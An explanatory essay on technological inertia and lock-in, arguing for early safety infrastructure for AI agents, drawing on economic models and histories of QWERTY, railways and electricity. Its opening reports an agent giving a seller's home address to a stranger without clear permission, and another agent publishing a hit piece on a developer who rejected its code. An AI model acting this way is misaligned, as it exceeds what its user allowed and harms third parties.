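# Technological inertia and building safety infrastructure for AI agents before it is essential

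## What are technological inertia and safety infrastructure?

Technological inertia is the tendency of a widely used technology to keep its form because changing it is expensive or requires many parties to act together. By the time people learn what protections a technology needs, inertia may make those protections hard to add. This problem now arises with AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions, such as buying goods or changing files, with limited human direction. Some researchers want to build safety infrastructure before much of daily life depends on agents. This infrastructure would consist of shared systems for identifying agents, overseeing them and repairing the damage they do.

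### An agent at work

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse, an agent that Meta had launched that month, deal with the buyers. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that within a day Muse had accepted an offer, given the buyer Robb's home address and agreed to a pickup. The buyer arrived late at night, and Muse sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb was out and did not know that anyone was coming.

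Arntz (2026), in *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home*, reports that Robb had granted Muse some permissions by entering his address as the pickup location and approving automatic replies. It is less clear whether this gave Muse permission to invite a stranger. According to Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, Meta's first response came from David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs, who said that in similar reports Muse had always turned out to have followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly, and that Meta was looking into this one. Sood thought the screenshots were consistent with Muse acting either with or without permission.

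Identifying this agent was fairly easy, at least afterwards, because the account belonged to Robb and the agent to Meta. Stopping it was harder. Robb had the authority to call off the visit but learned of it only when it was over. He then told Muse to check with him before agreeing to any more pickups. He could still refuse the sale, but the buyer now had his address. Similarly, Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Sataua that a user can later withdraw an agent's access to data, but there is "no taking back" what the agent has already seen. Records do not solve this problem either. Google's Agent Payments Protocol can show what information each party to a disputed transaction received, but it does not help a user whose agent has bought something without approval, according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026).

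In another case, from February 2026, nobody could even identify who was behind the agent. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python plotting library Matplotlib, rejected code submitted by an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him, which he describes in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported that the agent was still active on the code-hosting site GitHub and that nobody had claimed responsibility. The operator came forward in mid-February, but anonymously. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator rotated between models from different companies. Unlike Robb, who could at least complain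 to Meta, Shambaugh had no obvious person or firm to complain to.

Agents run on the same large language models as chatbots, but, as Sataua explains, an agent runs in a loop, which lets it take further steps while the user is not looking. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines agents by contrast with chatbots and traditional software. Unlike a chatbot, which interacts only with its user, an agent interacts directly with the world, for instance with a flight-booking website. It can also adapt to a vague instruction, whereas traditional software needs its task spelled out. The instruction "Sell my keyboard", for example, leaves open the price, the hour and how much to tell the buyer.

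The Harvard legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain treats agency as a matter of degree, with several dimensions that a designer can adjust. One of them, which he describes in Zittrain, Frazier and Patja (2024), *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents*, is how far an agent is "set it and forget it". An agent may keep running after the person who started it has lost interest or disappeared, which affects who can stop it.

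### Inertia, lock-in and retrofit

The early internet is a simple example of inertia. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program by Robert Tappan Morris, copied itself from machine to machine much further than he had intended. Experts ran most of the connected machines, and once they understood the worm they removed it fairly easily. Zittrain notes that the network later opened to everybody, but its underlying protocols changed little from when designers expected a small professional community.

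A protocol is a shared set of rules by which computers or agents exchange messages. HTTPS, for example, governs encrypted connections to websites. Agents are getting their own protocols. Tech Policy Press' *The internet was built for human agency* mentions the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to outside tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different vendors find one another and communicate. Protocols are a natural place to look for inertia because they work only when both sides follow them. One party can improve its own software quickly, but it cannot change a protocol without the other side.

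Lock-in is a narrower idea, in which users stay with a technology although a better one is available, because no one gains by switching alone. Suppose someone designs a good digital label that lets websites recognize AI agents. A company gains little by labeling its agents if no website can read the labels, and websites have little reason to add support for labels that no agent carries, so both may do nothing even if they would prefer that labels were in use.

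Inertia can exist without lock-in. A firm may be right to keep an old system that works if a replacement would cost more than it is worth. The survival of an old design is therefore weak evidence of lock-in. Anyone who alleges lock-in also has to show that a better design was available and that users would have been better off with it, even after the cost of switching.

Retrofitting means adding protection to a technology after people have widely adopted it. The expense comes from altering equipment and software already in use and, less obviously, from finding it. Zittrain illustrates the second problem by comparing machine-learning models to asbestos, which builders found useful and installed out of sight. When its dangers came to light, people had to find it before removing it. There is likewise no inventory of where companies have embedded AI models, who set them up or for what purpose.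 Zittrain concludes that marking agents when people introduce them is much easier than tracking them down later.

### Protection inside and outside the agent

Developers can make an agent safer by changing the agent itself, for example by training it to follow instructions more closely, filtering the data it learns from or rewording its standing instructions. Chan and colleagues call such measures system-level interventions. They propose agent infrastructure, which they define as technical systems and shared protocols, external to agents, that shape how agents interact with people, services and one another. This definition excludes the memory and computing power that an agent needs to run.

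Chan and colleagues use road traffic to explain the difference between system-level interventions and infrastructure. If drivers stand for AI agents, a driver training programme is a system-level intervention, while traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras are infrastructure. Training changes how a driver tends to behave on any road, whereas a roundabout slows down everyone who reaches it, well trained or not. An emergency lane is useful even when every driver is competent, because cars break down. They regard the two approaches as often complementary, just as a town with traffic lights still needs driving lessons.

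After the Robb affair, Meta could train Muse to ask before it gives out an address, a system-level intervention that would help Muse's users. Marketplace could instead build infrastructure that holds back any address an agent tries to send until the seller confirms, whichever company made the agent. Meta launched Muse as "secure by design" (Wheatley, 2026, *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse*), but the design of one product cannot settle how every agent and website should deal with each other. The MJ Rathbun case shows this limit more clearly. An operator who rotates between several companies' models can get around a safeguard that only one company has trained in. A rule that every agent account must be traceable to a responsible person would apply whichever model was running.

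"Safety infrastructure" here means the parts of agent infrastructure that protect people. Chan and colleagues sort agent infrastructure by three functions that roughly match the questions about Robb's agent: attributing actions to agents and users, shaping interactions, and detecting and remedying harm. Some safety infrastructure also has commercial uses. HTTPS made an online retail market worth trillions of dollars possible by protecting card payments. Browsers also warn users away from sites without HTTPS, which puts pressure on those sites to adopt it. Chan and colleagues imagine a certification system that would similarly warn people and other agents not to deal with an agent that lacks certain safeguards.

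The traffic comparison is more useful for explaining the concept than for predicting whether the infrastructure will work. A road authority can put a roundabout on the only road into town, but no single authority controls the places where agents act. An operator who dislikes one website's rules can go to another, or run the agent through an account that looks like a person's. Zittrain observes that when agents act at the borders between firms and marketplaces, nobody has to bear the risk, so perhaps nobody will. He suggests giving operators a reason to cooperate, such as capping liability for those whose agents carry a label. He also thinks a missing label would arouse suspicion, for instance at a pizza shop that receives an order for a thousand pizzas.

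### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge gave the classic statement of the timing problem, which later writers named after him, in *The social control of technology* (1980). As quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018), he argued that a technology can still be controlled in its early stages, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

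Collingridge's dilemma joins two claims that can be true or false separately. The first concerns information. Early on, people may know something about the harms, but too little to warrant intervening, so a regulator who acts early may be unable to defend the decision even if it later proves right. The second concerns power. Later on, people know what is wrong, but technological inertia has made changing it "costly and slow", though not impossible.

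The claims are separate, so they call for different responses. Better forecasting would ease the lack of information but would not prevent the loss of power. Keeping designs easy to alter would preserve that power, though people would still need to work out how to use it. Collingridge devoted much of his work to keeping decisions correctable. Genus and Stirling find that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma frequently, but most prominently when discussing the shortage of early information, and that few engage with the rest of his argument in depth.

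Zittrain puts the dilemma more briefly, saying that technologies seem to have two phases, "too early to tell" and "too late to do anything about it". This is harsher than Collingridge's version because it leaves no period in which people know enough and can still act. Zittrain still concludes that the effort should go into the early phase, since repair is so much harder later. But the difficulty of later repair is a reason to act early only if early action has a fair chance of addressing the right problem. Zittrain has a decent case for labels on agents, because a label could be useful against many different harms and nobody has to predict which of them will occur. It would be harder to make the same case for a protection designed around one particular harm that has not happened yet.

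### What "before it is essential" means

A protection becomes essential when ordinary use of a technology is unsafe without it. Building it before then means having it working before the harm is common. People therefore have to invest in it before they can see its benefit, which may never be visible.

Zittrain gives an example from the internet's design. Data crosses the internet in packets, which routers pass along one hop at a time, and a faulty configuration could send a packet round in circles for ever. Designers therefore gave each packet a "time to live", a limit on its number of hops, and routers discard packets that reach the limit. Zittrain credits this with preventing massive problems, and would like a similar limit on the number of steps an agent may take before a human has to revive it. Hardly anyone outside network engineering has heard of time to live. When a protection works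 from the start, no disaster occurs to show that it was needed, so the expense is hard to justify beforehand and the benefit is hard to measure afterwards.

Inertia brings forward the date by which work on a protection must begin, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a protection would take two years to build and spread if work began today, and the harm will be common in four years. If the task always takes two years, work can begin as late as two years from now. But if inertia makes the task half a year longer for each year of delay, work that begins after *s* years finishes after *s* + 2 + 0.5*s* years, so it must begin within 16 months to finish in time. Stronger inertia would make this deadline earlier. In practice nobody knows any of these numbers, and the date at which harm becomes common is probably the hardest to estimate.

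Protections differ in how early they need to be built. Chan and colleagues point out that an identifier for agents is useful only if other parties recognise it, whereas a tool for reversing an agent's mistakes helps its owner even if few others adopt one. They also accept that some infrastructure could wait, because it will be useful only once agents have abilities that are still some way off.

The case for building early therefore depends on how strong technological inertia is and whether anyone can know in advance which protection will be the right one. If people can usually change a widely used technology without too much difficulty once they see the harm, they lose little by waiting. Foresight matters because a protection that many parties adopt also becomes subject to inertia, so a poor early choice could be as hard to remove as the problem it was meant to prevent.

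## Why does a widely used technology become hard to change?

A widely used design has advantages that have little to do with its quality. Engineers have had time to improve it, other equipment works with it, and many workers know how to use it. Some businesses also make money from it and would rather keep it. A safer replacement has to overcome all these obstacles, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

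### Two technologies competing for adopters

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, showed how a small early lead can decide a market. In his model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters choose between them one at a time, as their old equipment wears out. Each picks whichever technology offers the higher payoff at that moment and keeps it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and nobody knows the order in which they will choose. Each technology's payoff also rises as more people adopt it, for example because engineers learn from its use and improve it.

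In the simplest version, A's payoff is *a* plus *r* times the number of its past adopters, and B's payoff is *b* plus *r* times the number of its own. The value of *a* is larger than *b* for people who lean toward A and smaller for people who lean toward B. An adopter therefore weighs their natural preference, the gap between *a* and *b*, against *r* times the leading technology's lead in adopters.

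Suppose the natural preference is worth 4 and each earlier adopter adds 0.5. At first everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead wanders like the count of heads minus tails in a series of coin tosses. If A gets 8 ahead, its extra adopters are worth 4, which cancels the other group's preference for B. Once the lead exceeds 8, everyone chooses A and the lead can only grow. The same holds for B. Arthur proves that one technology is certain to take the market eventually, but an observer who knows everyone's tastes still cannot predict which. With these numbers, it takes an average of 81 adopters for either side to get 9 ahead. Chance matters most near the start, when a lead of three raises A's probability of winning from one half to two thirds.

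Reversing the outcome later is expensive. When A leads by 100 adopters, the extra adopters are worth 50, so someone who naturally prefers B favors A by 46 and someone who naturally prefers A favors it by 54. Moving either one to B takes a subsidy slightly larger than that preference. A subsidy of 40 would move nobody, while 60 would move everybody. Arthur says a government trying to keep two such technologies in balance stands on a razor's edge, because small subsidies do nothing and large ones drive out the technology that was ahead.

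A government would have to pay the next 92 adopters in a row to choose B, at a total cost of about 2,500, before people who prefer B would choose it without payment. At the start, it could have locked in B for about 9 on average, since B needs only nine adoptions in a row and the government has to pay only the adopters who lean toward A. Arthur therefore advises a government with a clear favorite to tilt the process toward it at the outset. He also warns that a technology's eventual returns may be hard to determine and that exploring many alternatives is costly. This is an example of Collingridge's dilemma, because the subsidy is cheapest when people know least about whether B is worth subsidizing.

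The model leads to lock-in only if payoffs keep rising enough to outweigh differences in taste. If only the first six adopters of each technology raised its payoff, the largest possible advantage would be 3, less than the natural preference of 4, and A and B would share the market indefinitely. Payoffs can also fall with adoption. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out, which leaves room for other sources. Arthur mentions cotton spinning as a case where needs differed enough to keep two technologies in use. Ring frames were more efficient than the older mules but could spin only a narrow range of cotton grades, and manufacturers with access to different cotton kept both until the 1920s.

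Arthur's model also assumes that adopters cannot wait, do not look ahead and never deal with a firm that owns one of the technologies. Critics have focused on these assumptions. Douglas Puffert, an economic historian, illustrates the objection with a variant of the model in which A's payoff starts at 10 and gains 1 for every ten adopters, while B's starts at 4 and gains 3. Past 30 adoptions B would be better for everyone, but it never reaches that number if people look only at today's payoffs. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that a firm owning B could sell it below cost at first and recover the money later.

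This reply is strong when a technology has an owner who can foresee its payoffs. Puffert points out that foresight about new technologies is usually poor, so A may win because both suppliers and buyers wrongly expect it to stay ahead. The remedy is harder still for an open protocol, which anyone may use without paying, because nobody can raise its price later. Arthur (1989) found in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that even rational expectations about what later adopters will choose can make lock-in worse.

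### Network effects and excess inertia

Expectations matter most when a technology becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it, which is called a network effect. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, distinguish three sources of this effect. A telephone becomes directly more useful when more people have one. A popular computer attracts more software, which benefits its buyers indirectly. A common make of car is easier to get repaired, and foreign carmakers initially sold less partly because buyers knew that their service networks were limited.

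In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer will pay up to *r* + *v*(*y*), where *r* is the product's basic worth to that buyer and *v*(*y*) is the extra value of a network of expected size *y*. Buyers must choose before they know the network's actual size, so their expectations can be self-fulfilling. If they expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it will dominate. Several firms might have survived with the same costs and tastes if buyers had held different expectations.

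Katz and Shapiro assume that each additional user adds less value than the one before. A newcomer can therefore compete without matching the leader's size, although it must still become reasonably large. Making the products compatible would help it more, because its customers could then use the leader's network from the first day. But Katz and Shapiro find that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would make people better off overall. Small firms tend to favor it, sometimes even when it would leave society worse off.

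In *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986) argue that when a new standard arrives after many people have adopted an old one, and the transition has to be gradual, the first people to switch bear a disproportionate share of the temporary incompatibility. This can cause "excess inertia", in which users stay with the old standard even though they would gain from switching together.

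Suppose a firm exchanges messages with many partners and can use only one protocol at a time. Each partner it can reach is worth 1 on the old protocol and 1.2 on a safer one. If a share *p* of its partners have switched, staying is worth 1 − *p* and switching is worth 1.2*p*. Switching is better when 1.2*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means *p* is above 1/2.2, or about 45%. Every firm would be 20% better off if they all switched, but the first to switch would have no one to exchange messages with.

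Switching costs raise the threshold. If changing software and retraining staff costs 0.1 on the same scale, *p* has to exceed 1.1/2.2, or 50%. Switching together is still worthwhile, since each firm would end up with 1.1 instead of 1. Doubt about others' plans raises the threshold again. If experience suggests that only four in five partners who announce a switch will follow through, 62.5% have to announce before a firm can expect 50% to switch. Partners who reason the same way will hold back their own announcements, or make them and wait to see what happens.

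Extending the example over several years shows the timing problem that Farrell and Saloner describe. Suppose the share of partners on the safer protocol rises steadily from zero to 100% over ten years, and ignore switching costs. A firm that switches on the first day loses the equivalent of about 2.3 years of full access to its partners, compared with a firm that waits until the share reaches 45%. After that, both have the same connections. Waiting is sensible for each firm, but if every firm waits, the share never starts to rise.

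Network effects can also speed up a change. Once more than 45% of partners have moved, every further departure makes the old protocol less useful to those still on it. Farrell and Saloner call the opposite danger "excess momentum". Newcomers may adopt a new standard too readily because they do not bear the losses of the users they strand on the old one. Anyone proposing a safer protocol should therefore ask whether most of its potential users already have a working alternative. In a fast-growing field, most of next year's users may not have one yet.

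Users can get past the threshold in several ways. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists independent adoption by each user, negotiation in a standards organization, following a leader, and using converters or several systems at once. Following a leader works well if one party is large enough. A firm that does half its business with a single marketplace can profitably switch as soon as the marketplace does, whatever its other partners decide. Small groups can also switch on their own, because the 45% threshold applies to a firm's own partners, not to all firms. A firm with ten equally important partners can profitably switch once five of them have.

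Running both protocols at once lowers the adoption threshold further. If everyone who adopts the safer protocol also keeps the old one, an adopter loses no partners and gains 0.2 for each partner who has done the same. If the burden of running both is 0.02, adopting is worthwhile once 10% of partners have adopted. This is much easier to reach than 45%, but it has a drawback for safety measures in particular, because an attacker can keep using the old protocol while everyone still accepts it.

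### Equipment, skills and momentum

In these models a user makes one choice between two technologies, but real technologies come with other equipment, trained workers and organizations. Arthur thought that the most common case of lock-in differed from his model. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and by the time those conditions change, the users and the surrounding machinery have adapted to it.

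Durable equipment alone delays change only until it wears out, but railway gauge, the distance between the rails, has lasted much longer. Puffert notes that none of the original equipment built for the standard gauge in the early nineteenth century is still in use, yet more than half of the world's railway routes have that gauge. Track and wheels wear out at different times, and each replacement has to fit what remains. Few railways can afford to avoid this by replacing everything at once. Similarly, a firm can rewrite its own software in a few months, but the new version still has to exchange messages with programs that other firms have not rewritten.

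Sometimes a supplier can offer a new technology to new customers and leave existing customers on the old one. Thomas Edison's company began supplying direct current in Manhattan in 1882, and alternating current later became the norm because it could travel long distances. The city's utility stopped developing its direct-current system in 1928 but kept supplying major existing customers, according to Electricity Forum's *NYC pulls plug on DC service*. It converted the last of them in 2007, according to Con Edison's *2007 Annual Report*. Keeping the old system for those 79 years was tolerable because buildings on direct current neither harmed their neighbors nor stopped them from using alternating current. The same arrangement would work less well for a protection that a single unprotected user can undermine.

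The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "technological momentum" for the tendency of a large system to keep going in the same direction. He developed the idea in *Networks of Power*, his 1983 history of electrification. As *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains, engineers acquire specialized knowledge of a system, manufacturers build factories to make its parts, and investors and banks tie their money up in it. Professional societies, government agencies and universities also grow around it. Someone who wants to change the system therefore has to persuade or retrain many people.

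One of Hughes's cases is London, which had a great many small power stations, while Chicago and Berlin each came to rely on a few large ones. Hughes traced the difference partly to municipal boundaries and the interests of large potential customers, since the basic technology was available in all three cities. In an American Heritage interview, *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, he said the British valued their local governments highly and for many years protected them by rejecting large interregional systems. By the First World War the country had some 600 independent power stations, with many different voltages and frequencies, according to *The UK generation, transmission and distribution system*.

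The war industries' demand for power exposed the weakness of this arrangement. Several committees studied it, but little changed until a 1926 plan proposed connecting 126 of the largest and most efficient stations through a national grid, closing the others and standardizing the frequency. Wonders of World Engineering reports that the last tower of the main network went up in September 1933, less than six years after work began. Britain had taken longer than that to decide what to do. Much of the inertia seems to have come from divided authority, which better engineering could not have fixed.

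The harm from this inertia is harder to estimate. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* links London's scattered supply to slower industrial development, in contrast to Chicago's rapid growth, but the two cities differed in many other ways. The British arrangement also provided local control. People who defend an old arrangement may be protecting something that the proposed replacement would destroy, and a reformer who treats all resistance as inertia will miss this.

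A technology with momentum can still improve. The electricity industry kept its basic form while its machines became far more powerful. Hirsh and Sovacool's *Technological Systems and Momentum Change* describes how Chicago's electricity company installed a 5-megawatt steam turbine in 1905 and how American utilities were buying 1,300-megawatt units by 1972. Managers usually welcome inventions that preserve an existing system, which Hughes called "conservative", and resist those that disrupt it, which he called "radical". A protection that fits into the existing design is thus likely to spread more easily than one that requires a new design, even if the new design would be safer.

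### People who profit from the existing design

Some people understand the alternative well and resist it because they would lose from it. The large firms Katz and Shapiro describe, for example, benefit from incompatibility because it keeps their customers away from smaller rivals. Among American electric utilities, a much wider group benefited from keeping the existing system.

Hirsh and Sovacool trace how the electric utility system became hard to change. Samuel Insull, who ran a Chicago power company, argued as early as 1898 that power companies should accept government regulation because it would recognize them as legitimate monopolies, reduce the risk to investors and protect the companies from municipal takeovers. State regulators later had few resources to challenge the utilities, and the regulators enjoyed the prestige of overseeing an industry whose prices kept falling. Bankers earned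 money by financing power stations and manufacturers by equipping them, while universities trained the engineers. Customers were also content, as the price of residential electricity fell from about 544 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1892 to 10 cents in 1970, in 2004 prices. So many groups were doing well under the existing system that nobody had to organize opposition to change.

This coalition weakened when the benefits stopped. Turbines reached practical limits of size and efficiency in the 1960s and 1970s, fuel prices jumped after 1973, and utilities had to ask for higher rates. In 1978 Congress passed a law that, among many other things, encouraged small plants that used their leftover steam for industrial processes. These plants put 50% or more of their fuel's energy to use, compared with about 40% at the best utility stations. Once outsiders could produce power as cheaply as the utilities,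 it became difficult to argue that electricity generation was a natural monopoly, a result legislators had not intended. Hughes summarized how momentum changes as "a confluence of contingency, catastrophe and conversion", which suggests that an established system is hard to change on schedule.

Rules that once made sense can also protect an old design. Britain's railways carried coal in small, antiquated wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Many of the wagons belonged to collieries, and regulations required the railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay the owners high compensation. Puffert reports an estimate by the historian Peter Scott that larger wagons under railway ownership would have cut operating costs by about 56% and given society a return of about 24% on the investment. The railways could not earn a comparable return because they would have had to compensate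 the owners, and most of the savings would have come only after a large proportion of the old wagons had gone. The wagons disappeared after the government nationalized both the railways and the collieries.

Another historian, Van Vleck, defended the small wagons, arguing that they suited small deliveries and saved on road haulage. Scott found that few coal users benefited in this way. Puffert largely sides with Scott but notes that Scott did not ask whether the savings would have justified the cost of changing the rules. Unruh (2000) applies a similar analysis to energy and climate change in *Understanding Carbon lock in*, arguing that technologies and the institutions governing them lock in together. If so, a better machine may not be enough, and reformers may have to change the law or buy out those who would lose.

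### Why safety features spread more slowly

An ordinary improvement mostly benefits the person who adopts it. A faster computer helps its owner whether or not anyone else buys one. But much of the benefit of a safety feature often goes to other people. For example, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh. The agent's operator would have gained nothing by making it traceable. Shambaugh would have gained a good deal, but he had no say in how the operator set it up.

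The protocol example shows why this is a different problem from excess inertia. Suppose again that switching costs 0.1 and that the safer protocol creates an extra value of 0.2 for each partner. If all of that value goes to the users, each gains 0.1 once everyone has switched. They only have to coordinate, which a standards organization or a binding agreement might help them do. Now suppose that 0.15 of the 0.2 goes to outsiders, such as people whom an agent might otherwise defraud. Each user then gets only 0.05, which is less than the cost of switching. Even with perfect coordination, the users could unanimously reject the switch, although society as a whole would gain 0.1 per user.

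Farmers face both problems when they choose how to control pests. Puffert describes work by Cowan and Gunby on integrated pest management, which relies partly on predatory insects to eat harmful ones. Pesticide drifting from neighboring fields often makes this method impossible, so it is practical only if all the farms in an area adopt it. A farmer who sprays does not pay for the useful insects that die next door. When there are many farms, persuading every farmer to give up chemicals may cost too much. Farmers have sometimes switched because new or pesticide-resistant pests made spraying less attractive.

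Liebowitz and Margolis argue that ownership and contracts can resolve many network effects. A single owner of all the farms would count the lost insects as a cost. Neighboring farmers could also pay one another to stop spraying, at least if there were few of them. Such arrangements are much harder when the people at risk are strangers. Shambaugh could not have made a contract with the operator of an agent he had never heard of, and neither could the agent's other potential targets.

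Some protections are also of little use until almost everyone has them. In the protocol example, each partner who switches adds the same amount of value. A label that identifies AI agents might work differently. If only half of legitimate agents carried the label, a website that turned away all unlabeled agents would lose half of its legitimate agent traffic. It would probably let them in, along with any malicious agents, and the label would protect hardly anyone. If 95% carried it, the website could turn away the rest and lose little legitimate traffic. Early adopters would therefore bear the burden of labeling their agents long before the label did much good for anyone.

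A tool for undoing an agent's mistakes largely avoids these difficulties because it helps its own user. When a protection mainly benefits outsiders, somebody has to change what adopters gain or lose. In the protocol example, charging each user more than 0.05 for the harm that the old protocol does to others would make users want to switch together, although they would still have to get past the threshold.

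## How good is the evidence for lock-in?

Economic models show how people could get stuck with an inferior technology, but not how often this happens. Historical cases and experiments give fairly strong evidence that changing an established technology can be slow and expensive. There is much less evidence that people permanently keep a technology they know is worse when switching would be worth the cost. Economists have argued about this since the 1980s, largely over whether the QWERTY keyboard is an example.

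### The QWERTY keyboard

The standard English keyboard is called QWERTY after the first six letters on its top row. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, developed the layout in the early 1870s for a typewriter whose keys swung metal typebars up against the paper. The typebars often jammed, and rearranging the letters reduced the problem. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that the layout then survived through historical accident. The United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, and rival typewriters with no typebars to jam soon appeared. Some had the letters DHIATENSOR in the home row, which are enough to write over 70% of English words.

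David attributes QWERTY's victory to touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s and which teachers first adapted to QWERTY machines. Offices bought typewriters that trained typists could use, and typists learned the layout that offices had. Because manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply but typists could not easily learn a new layout, the main makers of machines without typebars began offering QWERTY too between 1895 and 1905.

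David concluded that the industry had standardized "on the wrong system". His main evidence was a keyboard layout that August Dvorak designed in the 1930s. According to David, U.S. Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that it would repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reexamined the typing trials and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. An internet post archived at Yarchive, apparently by the same two economists, says that the Navy compared dissimilar groups of typists and measured their progress differently. For the Dvorak group, the Navy compared speeds on the first and last days of training, but for the QWERTY group it compared average speeds over the first four days and the last four. If both groups had gained one word per minute every day for 20 days, this method would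 have shown a gain of 19 words per minute for the Dvorak group and only 16 for the QWERTY group.

The Navy study also had a conflict of interest. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) reports that Dvorak, then a naval officer, conducted and wrote it himself, although he stood to earn license fees from his patented layout. In 1956 Earl Strong ran a controlled trial with 20 typists for the U.S. government. He found that those using Dvorak's layout were less accurate, and he advised against adopting it. That trial is disputed too. *The Dvorak keyboard layout* (Interesting Thing of the Day) reports that Dvorak's supporters accuse Liebowitz and Margolis of leaving out relevant facts about Strong.

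The remaining estimates of Dvorak's advantage are modest. Puffert reports that the ergonomic studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite put it at 2% to 6% at most, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10%. If the advantage is 5% and retraining takes 100 hours, someone who types for two hours a day would save about six minutes a day and need roughly 1,000 working days, or four years, to recover the time. A beginner would avoid the retraining but would still find QWERTY on almost every other keyboard.

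This undermines David's claim that QWERTY was a costly mistake, but it explains little about how QWERTY won. Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's account of third-party typing schools. They argued that manufacturers could have trained typists on other layouts, but didn't show that any did so when QWERTY was taking over.

Galbraith and Kay go further and deny that QWERTY was an accident. Sholes's layout was a very good solution to the jamming problem because it put letters that rarely occur together on neighboring typebars. They find that in the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, letters on neighboring bars follow each other only 146 times, compared with 2,358 times if the same machine used Dvorak's layout.

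Galbraith and Kay's evidence about the inventors' intentions is weaker. They examined about 600 documents left by Sholes's partner James Densmore and found only a few minor references to keyboard design. They take this as a sign that the partners were guarding a trade secret, but the partners may have had more pressing problems. One letter from 1872 does record Densmore's difficulty with the new layout: "I had to unlearn as well as learn."

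A good original reason for a design does not explain why the design lasts after that reason has gone. By about 1900, typewriters with a different mechanism were replacing Sholes's, but they kept his layout. Galbraith and Kay think the layout survived because no alternative offers enough of an improvement. They also argue that QWERTY makes good use of alternating hands, which speeds up typing, but they tested this on only 15 common letter combinations. Shipman makes the same claim for Dvorak's layout, which puts the vowels under the left hand and the major consonants under the right.

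Computers provide better evidence. Almost any user can now rearrange the keys in software without buying a new machine or persuading anyone else to switch, yet QWERTY still dominates. Switching still means relearning how to type, but if Dvorak's layout were dramatically better, far more people would probably have made the effort. QWERTY is a reasonable example of an early design outliving its original purpose, but it is poor evidence that keeping such a design does much harm.

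David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, argued that sceptics of lock-in should have to show that the market has chosen the best technology, because economic theory gives no reason to presume this when network effects are present. He was replying partly to the economist Deirdre McCloskey, who had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. David called this reasoning circular, because it assumes that markets would already have corrected any market failure.

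McCloskey's question is still useful. A company of that size could buy its own keyboards and retrain its own staff, and it would have little reason not to if retraining paid for itself in ten days. Its failure to switch is therefore good evidence against the Navy's figure. But it is weak evidence that QWERTY causes no loss, because a company might well accept a loss of a few percent to avoid retraining every new recruit.

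Liebowitz and Margolis (2013), in *The Troubled Path of the Lock-In Movement*, complained that David and others now thought lock-in theories needed no empirical support while still claiming that the theories mattered for policy. The complaint is fair where policy is concerned. Network effects may mean we can't presume that the market chose well, but they don't show that a particular replacement would be worth its cost.

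David's better point is that an old design can look adequate today because people have spent heavily on working around its faults. His example is the millennium bug, a flaw in how older software stored dates, which he expected to cost about $300 billion to fix. Each repair may have been cheaper than starting again, but comparing the repaired system with its alternatives would leave out the money already spent.

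### Three degrees of path dependence

Part of this dispute is about what counts as a failure. An outcome is path dependent if it depends on the order of past events. Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, and illustrate them with imaginary versions of the home video format contest that JVC's VHS won against Sony's Betamax.

- In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. If the formats had been equally good, chance might have favored VHS and nobody would have lost by it.
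- In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known this at the time. Betamax might have proved better years later, in ways that the first buyers could not foresee.
- In third-degree path dependence, people could have known about the better option and had a feasible way to reach it, but did not. Most buyers might have preferred Betamax but chosen VHS because they did not know that others shared their preference.

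Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only the third degree implies a market failure, because only then did the market miss an achievable improvement. In a second-degree case, a government with the same information would have made the same mistake. They also count the cost of organizing a switch, so they regard not switching as efficient if getting everyone to switch would cost more than it is worth.

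The history of VHS and Betamax does not support the story that the better technology lost. Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years before VHS machines went on sale there in the summer of 1977. VHS was outselling Betamax within months, largely because its bigger cassettes could record for longer. Sony fell behind despite its head start, but network effects were probably still weak. Puffert notes that the video rental market, which later helped drive Betamax out, emerged only after VHS was well ahead.

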